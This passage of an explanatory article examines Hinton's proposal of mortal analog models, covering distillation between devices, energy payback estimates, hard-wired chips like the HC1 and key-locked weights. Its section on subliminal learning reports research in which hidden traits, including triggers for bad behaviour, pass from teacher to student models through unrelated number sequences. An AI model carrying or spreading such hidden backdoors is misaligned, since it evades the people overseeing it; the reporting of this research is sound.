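
Agreement with the real teacher rose in some cases, though usually only slightly. Where the rise was clear, it was larger on examples the teacher had got wrong than on those it had got right. This may be partly because agreement on the right answers had less room to rise. If independent networks already agree with the teacher on 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (invented figures), agreement can rise by at most 5 percentage points on the first group but by 60 on the second. Even so, a student that picks up its teacher's particular mistakes is a worse replacement than its score suggests.

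These results don't overturn the 2015 experiments, because a teacher that gave every digit the same probability could not have taught a student to recognise 3s without showing it any 3s. But they are evidence against using high temperatures, which reduced the agreement between student and teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also got their best language models at a temperature of 1.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the student matches the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong correlation between how closely students matched the teacher and how much they benefited from distillation, though no student matched completely.

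The students in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) had the same design as their teachers. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely students agreed with their teacher and how well they performed. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the students that agreed more with their teacher did worse. If the owner of a mortal model only needs a device that can do the same task, a student that behaves differently from its teacher may be fine. The difference is a problem if people rely on how the old device behaved in unusual cases.

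*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence that a student can keep its teacher's accuracy but lose its ability to decline questions when it should, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, or its knowledge of rare cases. It cites tests of distilled models for computer code, which found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy scores had not revealed.

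### How much information a lesson carries

Copying a trillion weights at 16 bits each moves $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits at once. The messages that a teacher can send a student are far smaller:

| Message | Bits | Messages needed to equal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One label out of 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 trillion |
| A sentence of 25 tokens | About 110 | 150 billion |
| Probabilities for 1,000 categories | 16,000 | 1 billion |
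| Probabilities for the next token, out of 50,304 | 805,000 | 20 million |

The figure for a sentence assumes that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones, so it carries $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Each probability takes 16 bits. The vocabulary size of 50,304 is that of Pythia, a family of small research models.

In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton explains that digital models can share knowledge quickly because copies of a model can train on different data and then average their weight changes. With a trillion connections, the copies exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Mortal models can't share knowledge this way because their weights aren't interchangeable. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes the alternative, getting a younger analog computer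 to mimic an older one, as "a slow and painful process".

The table gives the size of each message, not how much the student learns from it. Most of a teacher's 50,304 probabilities are close to zero and easy to predict, and an analog teacher's outputs would not be accurate to 16 bits. A student also doesn't need all the information in the weights, because many different sets of weights give nearly the same function. At 10 tokens a second, a teacher could send 20 million sets of probabilities in 23 days, a tiny fraction of the time needed for 20 trillion tokens. This suggests that the main limit is how fast the student can learn, not how many bits the teacher can send.

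The learning method may also waste most of the information it receives. Hinton notes that telling a positive example from a negative one takes only one bit, so each Forward-Forward layer can learn little from each example. He suggests dividing every layer into many small blocks that each make the decision separately. A layer with a thousand blocks would then have to satisfy a thousand bits of constraints.

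### When both devices are analog

None of the distillation experiments above used an analog teacher or student. Hinton's 2022 paper proposes using one device to teach another but doesn't test it, so what follows is inferred from the digital results and from how analog chips learn.

The student needs a learning method that works without a description of its hardware. Two of the methods covered earlier adapt easily. A contrastive circuit can nudge its outputs toward the teacher's instead of toward a label. Random perturbation can use the distillation loss in place of the usual one, although each trial then reduces all the teacher's probabilities to a single number.

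Forward-Forward is less straightforward, because its layers only separate positive from negative examples and have no target probabilities to match. One possible solution is to pick the label for each positive example at random according to the teacher's probabilities, and the label for each negative example with equal chances for every category. If a layer learned to separate the two perfectly, and both kinds were equally common, its goodness for label $i$ out of $K$ would satisfy

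$$\text{goodness}_i - \theta = \ln(K p_i)$$

For the dog photograph at temperature 4, this gives 0.52 for dog, 0.02 for wolf and −1.23 for car. The gaps between them, 0.5 and 1.25, equal the gaps between the teacher's scores divided by the temperature. So Forward-Forward could in principle learn from the relative scores the teacher gives to wrong answers. But the most accurate way to use such a network is to run it once for every possible label, which is practical for ten digits but not for 50,304 tokens.

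The teacher also has to be working, unless somebody saved its outputs before it failed. Busbridge and colleagues list saving outputs as one way to reduce the compute needed for distillation. For 20 trillion tokens, saving every probability at 16 bits would take about 2 exabytes, a million times the storage needed for the weights of a copyable model of the same size. Saving only the 20 most likely tokens at each step would reduce this to about 1.6 petabytes. Such an archive would preserve the knowledge after the device fails, in a digital form that anyone with access, including a thief, could copy.

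Saved outputs don't include answers to new questions, however. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, so the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, but the teacher must still be running. A student that learns only from saved outputs may go wrong once its own errors take it into situations they don't cover, which Wang lists among the losses of ordinary distillation.

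The outputs of a live analog teacher vary with noise, and averaging them over repeated runs multiplies the teaching time. If the chip drifts over weeks of lessons, the student's early and late lessons will come from slightly different functions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). For example, they told a language model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have since passed on capabilities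 and hidden triggers for bad behaviour in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical reason. If both networks start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The student may then pick up other behaviour that came with the teacher's change in weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded that a shared starting point was required.

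More recent experiments show that it isn't, although it can help a great deal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers that they generated. They counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than any student in a control group:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
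|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In OLMo, another family of models, using the same model for both roles again gave the strongest effect, with a median rise of 9.6 points. But sharing only the starting weights gave 2.1 points, no more than the 2.5 points for models that shared neither starting weights nor training text. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo models did occur, but it was also weak.

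Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that had the same number frequencies, which preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia. The preference also passed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the kind of distillation that Hinton proposed for mortal models. This took fewer training steps than learning from numbers.

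These results suggest that hidden traits would usually pass only weakly between mortal models, because device mismatch gives two devices different effective weights even if they start with the same stored values. The effect could be stronger if a manufacturer loaded one pretrained model into every chip and let each chip adjust it, because the devices would then start out nearly alike. None of these studies tested networks with hardware differences, so how much mismatch it takes to weaken the effect is unknown.

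### Errors over generations

If each mortal device teaches its successor, small losses could build up. Suppose each student matches 98% of its teacher's answers, and each new disagreement is independent of earlier ones and never restores an old answer. After $n$ generations, $0.98^n$ of the first device's answers survive, which is about 82% after ten generations. With 95% agreement, about 60% survive after ten generations.

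Some of those changed answers would be improvements rather than lost knowledge. Students in the scaling-law experiments sometimes did better than their teachers. Training on correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs, as the 2015 loss allows, can also help each generation correct inherited mistakes. A line of devices could stay equally accurate for a long time while its behaviour became very different from the first device's.

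Rare knowledge is probably at more risk. Wang cites work on models trained repeatedly on other models' output, which found that unusual cases can disappear while average performance still looks acceptable. If a device's lessons never cover a rare subject, its successor has only indirect evidence about it, like the student that had to learn about 3s from 2s and 8s. The next student would then learn from that student's weaker version. Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding about copied errors suggests that a teacher's mistakes could be more persistent, at least where nobody has correct labels to train on. Their experiments covered only one generation, so this too is an extrapolation.

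A manufacturer could avoid the chain by keeping one digital teacher, or an archive of its outputs, and training every new device from that. Each device would be one step from the original, no matter how many had failed before it. But the knowledge would no longer be mortal, except for what each device had learned on its own.

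## Could mortal models compete with copyable ones?

Mortal models could probably compete in small devices that have little power and need to learn about their own surroundings. For large general-purpose models, lower energy use would be unlikely to outweigh the benefits of copying. Hinton came to this view within months of proposing mortal computation.

### What copying provides

Developers train a large copyable model on thousands of machines at once. The machines start with the same weights, but each processes different text and calculates how it would change every weight. They average those changes and apply the result. If three machines would change a weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, all three change it by +0.02, so their copies of the model remain identical. In the ideal case, 10,000 machines can do in four days what would take one machine a century. The real speed-up is smaller, because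 exchanging the changes takes time and each extra machine improves the average by less.

Mortal devices can't pool their learning like this, even if they all do the same task equally well. A unit that detects edges on one device may be in the same position as a unit that detects colours on another, so averaging the changes to their weights would mix updates for two unrelated functions.

The owner of a copyable model can spread the cost of training it over every user. Wright and colleagues say that over a billion people use AI products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Serving another user takes more computing but no more training, whereas a mortal model has to be taught again on every new device.

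Copying also makes a model easier to maintain. A developer who finds a flaw can correct one set of weights and send the same file to everyone. An engineer can reproduce a customer's problem on another machine, and a test of one copy applies to the rest. Each mortal device needs separate training to correct a flaw, and the results may differ between devices. Wright and colleagues expect variation and damage to cause problems for current ways of controlling AI behaviour, including training from human feedback and "machine unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a model.

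Variation between devices does have one advantage, which is that combining their answers can improve accuracy. Suppose three devices each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time, while three identical copies that make the same mistakes stay at 80%. Wright and colleagues suggest building large systems from many slightly different analog devices, with a digital model that learns which device to use for what. They also consider making manufacturing more variable on purpose. But devices built to one design would probably share many of their mistakes, and a digital developer can get the same benefit by training several different models.

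### Hinton's change of mind

In an interview quoted on the web page *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says he realised the advantage of being digital while working at Google on "analog large language models that would use much less power". In a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023, when it struck him that digital intelligence "might just be better than the analog intelligence we've got".

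Hinton gives two reasons in the abstract for his Cambridge lecture that May, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Digital models can pool what they learn, and they can use backpropagation, which he says scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that digital AI "may soon be much more intelligent than us". For a lecture at MIT later in 2023, he added that pooling is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

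Hinton has kept to this argument since. The June 2025 abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page describes digital models as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". An attendee's notes on a Toronto lecture that year, *Frontiers of AI*, record the conclusion that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available. In a June 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he had always expected more brain-like AI to be smarter, until he saw that digital models had something "much better than our brains".

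Most of these comparisons are between digital AI and people, so they are an imperfect guide to mortal chips. People share knowledge mainly through language, but one chip could give another its full set of output probabilities. Chatbots also know more than any person partly because their makers give them far more text, hardware and energy. The point about backpropagation may also weaken, because simulations by Wu, Gokmen and colleagues suggest that analog arrays could use it with digital help.

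The argument from pooling is harder to answer, at least for models that need more data than one device could process in a reasonable time. But a company could still train one large digital model and use it to teach many small mortal devices, which would benefit from the pooled training without taking part in it. The company would have to weigh the energy each device saves against the energy used to teach it.

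### How long would a device take to pay back its training?

Let $T$ be the energy needed to teach one device and $s$ the energy it saves per token compared with a digital device. After $T/s$ tokens, the device has saved as much energy as teaching it used.

As an example, take a language model with $10^9$ weights that trains on $10^{11}$ tokens. Assume that each training token takes three multiply-adds per weight, one to run the network and two to work out the changes. Assume also that the analog chip uses 0.05 pJ for each multiply-add, with its converters and control circuits included. Then:

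$$T = 10^9 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 0.05\ \text{pJ} = 15\ \text{megajoules}$$

For the digital device, assume 1 pJ per multiply-add, the figure that Wright and colleagues use for 8-bit arithmetic and consider generous. The saving per token is:

$$s = 10^9 \times (1 - 0.05)\ \text{pJ} = 0.95\ \text{millijoules}$$

Dividing the two gives a break-even point of about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ tokens. A device producing 10 tokens a second continuously would take about 50 years to reach that point.

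All these inputs are assumptions, and the analog ones are optimistic. No programmable analog chip yet holds a billion weights, and the assumed 0.05 pJ is below the 0.08 pJ implied by EnCharge's rating for the whole EN100. The calculation also assumes that a chip can learn as efficiently as it runs, with no extra energy for changing its weights.

The number of weights appears in both $T$ and $s$, so it cancels out:

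$$\frac{T}{s} = \frac{3D}{r - 1}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $r$ is how many times more energy the digital chip uses per multiply-add. With $r = 20$, the device has to produce about 16 tokens for every 100 it trained on to make up for the energy used in training. A bigger model takes longer to do this only because it usually needs more training tokens.

Changing one assumption at a time can alter the result completely:

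| Change to the example | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 50 years |
| 20 billion training tokens | 10 years |
| 1 billion training tokens | 6 months |
| 1,000 tokens of use a second | 6 months |
| Digital device uses 17 pJ per multiply-add | 2.8 years |
| Digital device uses 0.1 pJ per multiply-add | 950 years |
| Learning on the device takes three times as many tokens | 150 years |

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight would suggest 20 billion tokens for a model with one billion weights, though makers of small language models often train them for much longer. One billion tokens might be enough to adapt a model that already works fairly well, but not to train a language model from scratch.

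The 17 pJ case adds the energy of fetching a 4-bit weight from separate memory, using the low end of the range given earlier. This is the right comparison for a device with one user and an ordinary memory chip. If training also took only 20 billion tokens, the mortal replacement for that device would take about seven months to save as much energy as its training used.

However, heavily used digital hardware rarely needs much energy per token. A machine that produces thousands of tokens a second is usually serving many people, so it can batch their requests. A robot that processes video all day might be an exception.

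The 0.1 pJ result is the most damaging to mortal computation because it is close to the peak rating of the Metis, a digital chip that computes inside its memory. At that level, halving the energy per multiply-add would not save enough energy over a device's lifetime to make up for the energy used in training. In a forum discussion of Hinton's proposal, a commenter could think of no use that an ordinary model wouldn't serve better and, in the long run, more cheaply. The gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, largely accepted the point and replied that the benefits Hinton imagines require only computing in memory.

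A copyable model can also move to better hardware when it becomes available. Wright and colleagues assume that GPUs will improve by a factor of less than 1.5 each year. At that upper limit, a digital chip using 1 pJ today would have a successor using 0.05 pJ in a little over seven years. The owner of the mortal device would then still be 43 years from breaking even.

### The teacher's energy and the number of students

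The example leaves out the teacher's energy use. A digital teacher of the same size would use another 100 megajoules to process $10^{11}$ tokens, over six times as much as the student. But it only has to do this once if the company saves its outputs and reuses them. Shared among a million devices, the teacher's energy comes to 100 joules per device.

Saving the 20 most likely tokens at every step, in the compact form described earlier, would take about 8 terabytes. A copyable model with a billion 8-bit weights fits in one gigabyte, so each mortal device would receive about 8,000 times as much data. A factory could send the same training data to thousands of devices at once, which would be more practical than training each one in its owner's home.

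Training the digital model also takes energy, 300 megajoules at 1 pJ per multiply-add. If a million devices use copies of it, each device's share is 300 joules, compared with 15 megajoules to train a mortal device. If only one device needs the model, mortal training uses a twentieth of the energy. The two are equal at 20 devices. Mortal computation therefore compares worst in mass-produced devices that all need the same knowledge, and best where each device needs to learn something different.

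The cost of the energy hardly matters for a household device. Fifteen megajoules is about 4 kilowatt-hours, which costs about a dollar in many places. At 10 tokens a second, the saving is less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour a year. Learning time would matter more, since a device learning at 5 watts would occupy the factory's equipment for 35 days.

### Where mortal devices have the best case

A device may be worth teaching even if it never saves as much energy as the teaching used, because energy from a factory wall socket is much cheaper than energy from a small battery. At 10 tokens a second, the digital device in the example uses 10 milliwatts for arithmetic and the mortal one uses 0.5 milliwatts. A coin battery, which stores roughly 2,400 joules, would last less than three days in the digital device and eight weeks in the mortal one, ignoring everything else that uses power. For a hearing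 aid or a medical implant, the longer battery life could matter far more than the 15 megajoules used for teaching.

Sensors also make up for the energy used to train them much sooner than language models do. For example, a microphone attached to a factory pump could learn how that pump normally sounds and report any change. A network with a million weights would fit on the largest programmable analog arrays. If it learned from $10^8$ short sound samples at 100 a second, training would take 12 days. With the same energy figures as before, it would make up for its training energy after another 44 hours of use.

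The pump sensor suits a mortal model in other ways too. A microphone already produces a varying voltage, so an analog network could use the signal without first converting it to bits. Every pump sounds a little different, so pooling lessons from thousands of pumps would help less than pooling text does for a chatbot. If the sensor fails, a replacement can learn the sound again in under two weeks. However, the digital version's arithmetic would take only 0.1 milliwatts, so a mortal version could save very little power. That saving would be worthwhile only if the sensor ran on something like harvested vibration or a battery meant to last for years.

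Training a device is more worthwhile the longer it stays in service, which favours machines that people rarely replace, but only if the hardware lasts. Wright and colleagues warn that analog devices may have shorter safe lifetimes than digital ones, mentioning damage from cosmic radiation and repeated heating and cooling. A device that keeps learning could adapt to slow changes in its own components, provided it keeps getting feedback on its errors. A pump sensor might get that feedback from maintenance records, but a remote sensor that nobody checks would get none.

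Learning during use might also make an individual device more capable. At a 2026 event reported by Workday, Hinton said that current digital models lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly to store recent information. Today's transformers keep their weights frozen while they process a text. This suits data centres partly because a machine can serve a whole batch of users with one set of weights. If each user's weights changed during a conversation, the machine would have to read a separate set for each user, and most of the saving from batching would disappear.

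A mortal device has only one set of weights and usually only one user, so it loses nothing by changing them. This could be an advantage for a household robot that must remember where things are and how its owner likes them done. The robot would need components that can withstand constant rewriting, which Wright and colleagues list as a long-standing problem for programmable analog memory. But a digital device with one user could use fast weights too, since it doesn't process several users' requests in a batch with shared weights.

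### Sharing most of the weights

A manufacturer could avoid most of the teaching by giving every device the same main network and training only a small correction on each, as Wright and colleagues propose for their fixed analog devices. If all the devices behave alike, it can train one correction and copy it to the rest.

Training the correction should take far fewer examples than training the whole model, because the main network already contains most of the knowledge. If $10^8$ tokens were enough, a thousandth of the number in the earlier example, the energy would fall from 15 megajoules to 15 kilojoules, even if each token took the full three multiply-adds per weight. At 10 tokens a second, the device would save that much energy in 18 days. Wright and colleagues think forward passes alone may be enough to train the correction.

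The manufacturer would have to give up some of the freedom that Hinton wanted, because a small correction is enough only if the devices are already similar. Their wiring and response curves would have to stay well within the range that such a correction can repair.

How mortal the result is depends on what the correction has learned. Suppose the correction has four million adjustable numbers, equal to 0.4% of the billion in the main network. If they only compensate for faults in the hardware, the owner loses nothing of value when the device fails, because a new device would need a different correction anyway. If they also store what the device learned from its owner, that knowledge is lost unless the old device can teach the new one.

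A designer could keep the two kinds of learning separate. One correction would make every device behave as much like a common standard as possible. A second, stored digitally, would hold what the device learned in use, and could then be moved to a new device with little loss. The better the hardware correction works, the more of the model can be copied, including anything learned on the device.

Such devices could gain some benefits of pooled learning without moving weights. Wright and colleagues suggest that each device could record its most surprising experiences, and that developers could train the next generation on a selection of these records. Lessons would spread with each new product, perhaps once a year, whereas the copies in a digital training run share what they learn at every step.

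## How do mortal models differ from models hard-wired or locked to digital chips?

A maker can tie a model to particular hardware without making the model mortal. The maker can build the weights into a chip's circuits or into the structure of a material such as glass, or encrypt them so that only chips with the right key can run the model. In each case the maker still has a digital original and can produce another working copy from it. A model that learned in place on a mortal device has no such original, so its owner may lose the model along with the device.

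### A language model in silicon

The HC1, the chip with Llama 3.1 8B wired in, is the only hard-wired language model described here that anyone has built. Taalas calls it a "technology demonstrator" and gives its area as 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. It has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven per weight, and these also do the arithmetic.

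Bajic reports in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times the previous best, and draws a tenth of the power. The closest competitors in speed were other specialised chips, and the speed advantage over GPUs is larger than the factor of ten that Wright and colleagues give. Itdaily reports a factor of 28 over a recent Nvidia GPU in *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, and CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports a factor of 73 over the older H200. All these figures are for a single user, and Taalas ran the tests of its own chip. A GPU serving many users in a batch produces far more tokens in total than any one of them receives, so the gap in total output would be smaller.

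Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* puts the chip's power at around 200 watts. If it draws that at full speed, the energy per weight is:

$$\frac{200\ \text{W}}{17{,}000\ \text{tokens/s} \times 8 \times 10^9\ \text{weights}} \approx 1.5\ \text{pJ}$$

That is three times the 0.5 pJ budget for Hinton's trillion-weight network, but far below the 16 to 47 pJ a conventional machine uses to fetch a 4-bit weight for one user. The HC1 reaches this level with ordinary digital circuits and no learning on the device. It would still not run Hinton's network on 5 watts, because a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips, which would probably draw more than 5 watts even when idle.

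Taalas compressed the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which Bajic acknowledges makes the model somewhat worse than the version that runs on GPUs. Taalas planned to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation, the HC2, which CBINEWS says is aimed at models of about 20 billion parameters.

Nobody can rewrite the main weights of an HC1, but the chip accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour. Developers can store and copy an adapter like any other file. A larger change requires a new chip, and the owner would have to replace every chip in use. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months, and that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next.

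Anyone with the design and access to a suitable factory can make more HC1s. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a photomask, a kind of stencil, and the masks for the two layers that change from model to model contain the whole model. A company that hard-wired a secret model would therefore have to trust its manufacturer with the weights.

A stolen HC1 would run for the thief as it did for its owner. Its weights are not secret, because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. If the model were private, a thief could strip the chip layer by layer and photograph the patterns under an electron microscope to read the weights. Engineers have long read small read-only memories this way, though each weight on HC1 takes up only about 0.1 square micrometres. A blurred image may still be good enough, because each weight can have only a few possible values. All the chips are also the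 same, so a second chip can supply whatever the thief damaged on the first. A thief could not combine two mortal devices this way, because their weights would differ.

Hard-wired chips have attracted more commercial interest than mortal ones. In August 2026, AMD, one of the largest chip designers, agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to 박 (2026).

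### Storing weights in the route of a wire

Larger models are harder to hard-wire because they don't fit on one chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the obvious method would spread GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, over more than 200 chips. Each chip would contain a different part of the model and need its own set of masks, at around $30 million a set, so the masks alone would cost about $6 billion.

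Their proposed design stores each weight in the route that a wire takes. GPT-oss uses 4-bit weights, so a weight can have only 16 different values. Each artificial neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each value, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 3, 5, 1 and 4, with weights of 2, −1, 2 and −1. The inputs 3 and 1 go to the region for 2, and the inputs 5 and 4 go to the region for −1:

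$$2 \times (3 + 1) + (-1) \times (5 + 4) = 8 - 9 = -1$$

This takes two multiplications instead of four. A neuron in GPT-oss has 2,880 inputs, and the design reduces its multiplications from 2,880 to 16. The chip also reads the inputs one bit at a time, so most of the adding becomes counting.

The wires that encode the weights are all in a few upper layers of the chip, where the features are large enough for cheaper masks. The model then fits on 16 chips, which can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later version with new weights. Updates are still very expensive, but a company that already spends billions of dollars running a model might accept the cost.

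Nobody has manufactured the chips. Their predicted efficiency of 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times that of an H100, comes from detailed layouts. The planned density of about 9 million weights per square millimetre is realistic, because the HC1 already fits nearly 10 million in the same area, although most of those are probably smaller, 3-bit numbers.

The comparison with the GPU is less convincing. A factor of 1,047 implies that the H100 used about 29 joules per token. At the 11.68 pJ per bit given earlier for its memory, reading all 120 billion weights would take 5.6 joules, and GPT-oss 120B uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. The GPU was evidently producing few tokens for the power it drew, as the implied speed of 45 tokens a second also suggests. A busy data centre would batch requests and use much less energy per token, so the hard-wired chip's advantage there is probably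 well below 1,000-fold. Comparing total costs over three years, Liu and colleagues find that the hard-wired chips do 8.6 times as much work per dollar as H100s if the weights change every year, and 12.7 times if they never change.

The Hardwired-Neurons design has much the same consequences for the owner as the HC1. The original is a file, the masks can produce any number of identical sets of chips, and anyone who can image the wiring can see the weights. A thief would need all 16 chips to get the whole model.

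### A glass tube with a trillion parameters

Both chips still do digital arithmetic. In the physical foundation models that Wright and colleagues propose, the material itself does the computing. Their main example is the block of glass described earlier, in which small variations in refractive index encode the weights. A trillion-parameter version would be a tube 1 metre long and 1 millimetre across, with about one cubic micrometre of glass per parameter.

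A device in front of the tube writes the input onto a pulse of laser light, for example by making some parts of the beam brighter than others. Variations in the glass scatter and recombine the light, and detectors at the far end read the result. With weak light, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the whole tube acts as a single layer. A deep network also needs the curve $f$ between its layers. Wright and colleagues would get this effect from short, intense pulses, which briefly change the refractive index of the glass.

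The light passes through all the parameters without a separate energy cost for each, so most of the energy goes into creating the pulse and reading the output. For a trillion parameters, they assume 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs and estimate 100 microjoules per run, mostly because the pulse has to be intense. That comes to 0.0001 pJ per parameter. Their estimate for a GPU is 1 joule per run, or 10,000 times as much. The gap widens with size, because the numbers of inputs and outputs grow only with the cube root of the number of parameters $P$:

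$$E_{\text{glass}} \propto P^{1/3} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{GPU}} \propto P$$

A network a thousand times larger would need ten times the energy in glass and a thousand times the energy on GPUs.

These figures describe a device that doesn't exist. Wright and colleagues say their estimates for the surrounding electronics are "probably not even accurate to within an order of magnitude". They assume that the glass absorbs very little light, and don't know how to manufacture the tube or whether a network of this type could match a transformer. They also tried to make similar estimates for grids of fixed resistors, the closest equivalent to today's analog chips, but left them out because the results depended so heavily on assumptions about losses in the wires.

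Developers would train the network by simulating how light moves through the glass, so the weights would begin as a digital design. The real tube would differ from the simulation. Some errors would be the same in every copy, because the simulation was wrong or the factory always makes a feature slightly too large, and others would vary from copy to copy.

Suppose an output should be 1.00, but three finished tubes give 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12. The maker can work out one correction, dividing the output by 1.10, and copy it to every tube. The tubes then give 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. Removing the remaining 2% errors takes a separate correction for each tube, and those corrections are the mortal part of the model. In a real tube they would be small neural networks rather than single numbers, because the errors would depend on the input.

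A competitor with a stolen design would need a similar manufacturing process, and would have to work out its own shared correction if its factory made different errors. A stolen tube would work for the thief as long as its correction came with it. Its parameters would be much harder to read out than an HC1's, because they vary continuously through the depth of the glass rather than being limited to a few recognisable patterns. The fixed structure also makes the model difficult to tamper with, which Wright and colleagues count as a security benefit, but it prevents the maker from fixing most flaws in a tube it has already sold. The maker could change the small digital networks around the tube, but other fixes would have to wait for the next product, perhaps a year later.

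Simulating networks far beyond a trillion parameters may become too expensive, so Wright and colleagues suggest materials whose parameters change through the hardware's internal dynamics after manufacture. Such a device would be fully mortal, because it would have no complete digital design and whatever it learned would exist only in the material.

### Locking a model with a key

A key-locked model is a normal digital model that its owner has encrypted. It runs on standard chips and saves no energy. The lock only controls which chips can use the weights.

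Secure processors are the most developed way to lock a model to a digital chip. The owner encrypts the weights and can then store them anywhere. Each processor contains a private key from the factory. In a step called attestation, the processor uses this key to sign a statement identifying the chip and the software it is running. If the owner's server accepts the statement, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that processor can read. The processor then decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. Nvidia has offered this mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

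The owner can authorise a thousand chips by sending each one a short key, typically 32 bytes, without changing the encrypted file. The owner can also replace the weights at any time, or refuse to resend the key after a chip restarts. If an authorised chip fails, another can take its place within minutes.

Other chips derive a key from tiny variations in their own manufacturing, using a physically unclonable function. A common version uses static memory cells. Each cell has two nearly identical halves, and because of tiny differences between them, most cells have a value, 0 or 1, that they settle on nearly every time the power comes on. The pattern across thousands of cells serves as a fingerprint of the chip. The chip can work out its key again from this fingerprint, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off.

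A few cells give a different value each time, so the chip has to correct errors. In a simple scheme, the maker hides each bit of the key behind five bits of the fingerprint. It writes the key bit five times and records where the two rows differ, with a 1 for each difference. The chip can store that record openly:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint at the factory | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Key bit, repeated | 1 1 1 1 1 |
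| Stored record of differences | 0 1 0 0 1 |
| Fingerprint later, with one error | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Fingerprint combined with the record | 1 1 0 1 1 |

The majority of the last row is 1, the correct key bit. A different chip with the fingerprint 0 0 1 0 1 would get 0 1 1 0 0, whose majority is 0, the wrong bit. Another chip will get about half the bits right by luck, but it has essentially no chance of getting all the bits of a 256-bit key. Real products need stronger error correction. If each cell had a 5% chance of flipping, a majority of five would be wrong about once in 860 times, and about a quarter of all attempts to rebuild a 256-bit key would fail.

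Such keys are in commercial use. AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chips, for example, can use one to protect the key that decrypts their software, and the same method would work for a file of model weights.

Developers can also alter the network itself instead of encrypting it. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed training a network together with a secret key in the hardware. The key's bits determine which units have the sign of their input reversed. If a unit's weighted sum is 0.3 and its curve $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, the unit outputs 0.3 without the reversal and 0 with it. The weights give poor results on a chip without the key, but someone with enough suitable training data could try to retrain them. Retraining would not work against proper encryption.

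Researchers have broken both kinds of lock on real hardware. In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues read the fingerprint of one chip's memory and used a focused ion beam to make a second chip produce the same fingerprint (*Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*). In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD secure processors and showed that an attacker could use such keys to fake the attestation for Nvidia's secure mode too. An owner who trusted the fake attestation could then send the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

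Whether a thief can use a stolen key-locked chip therefore depends on where its key comes from. Once unplugged, a secure processor holds only encrypted weights or none, and it can't get the decryption key again without the owner's server. A device that makes its own key from a fingerprint may start up and run the model. If the thief extracts the key from either one, they can copy the entire model like any other file.

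A fingerprint key and a mortal model both depend on device mismatch, but the key reduces it to a few hundred bits. A thief who finds those bits has the whole model. In a mortal network the mismatch affects every weight, so knowing a few hundred of the differences would be of little use. For the same reason, the owner can easily back up a locked model but not a mortal one.

### Who still has the model?

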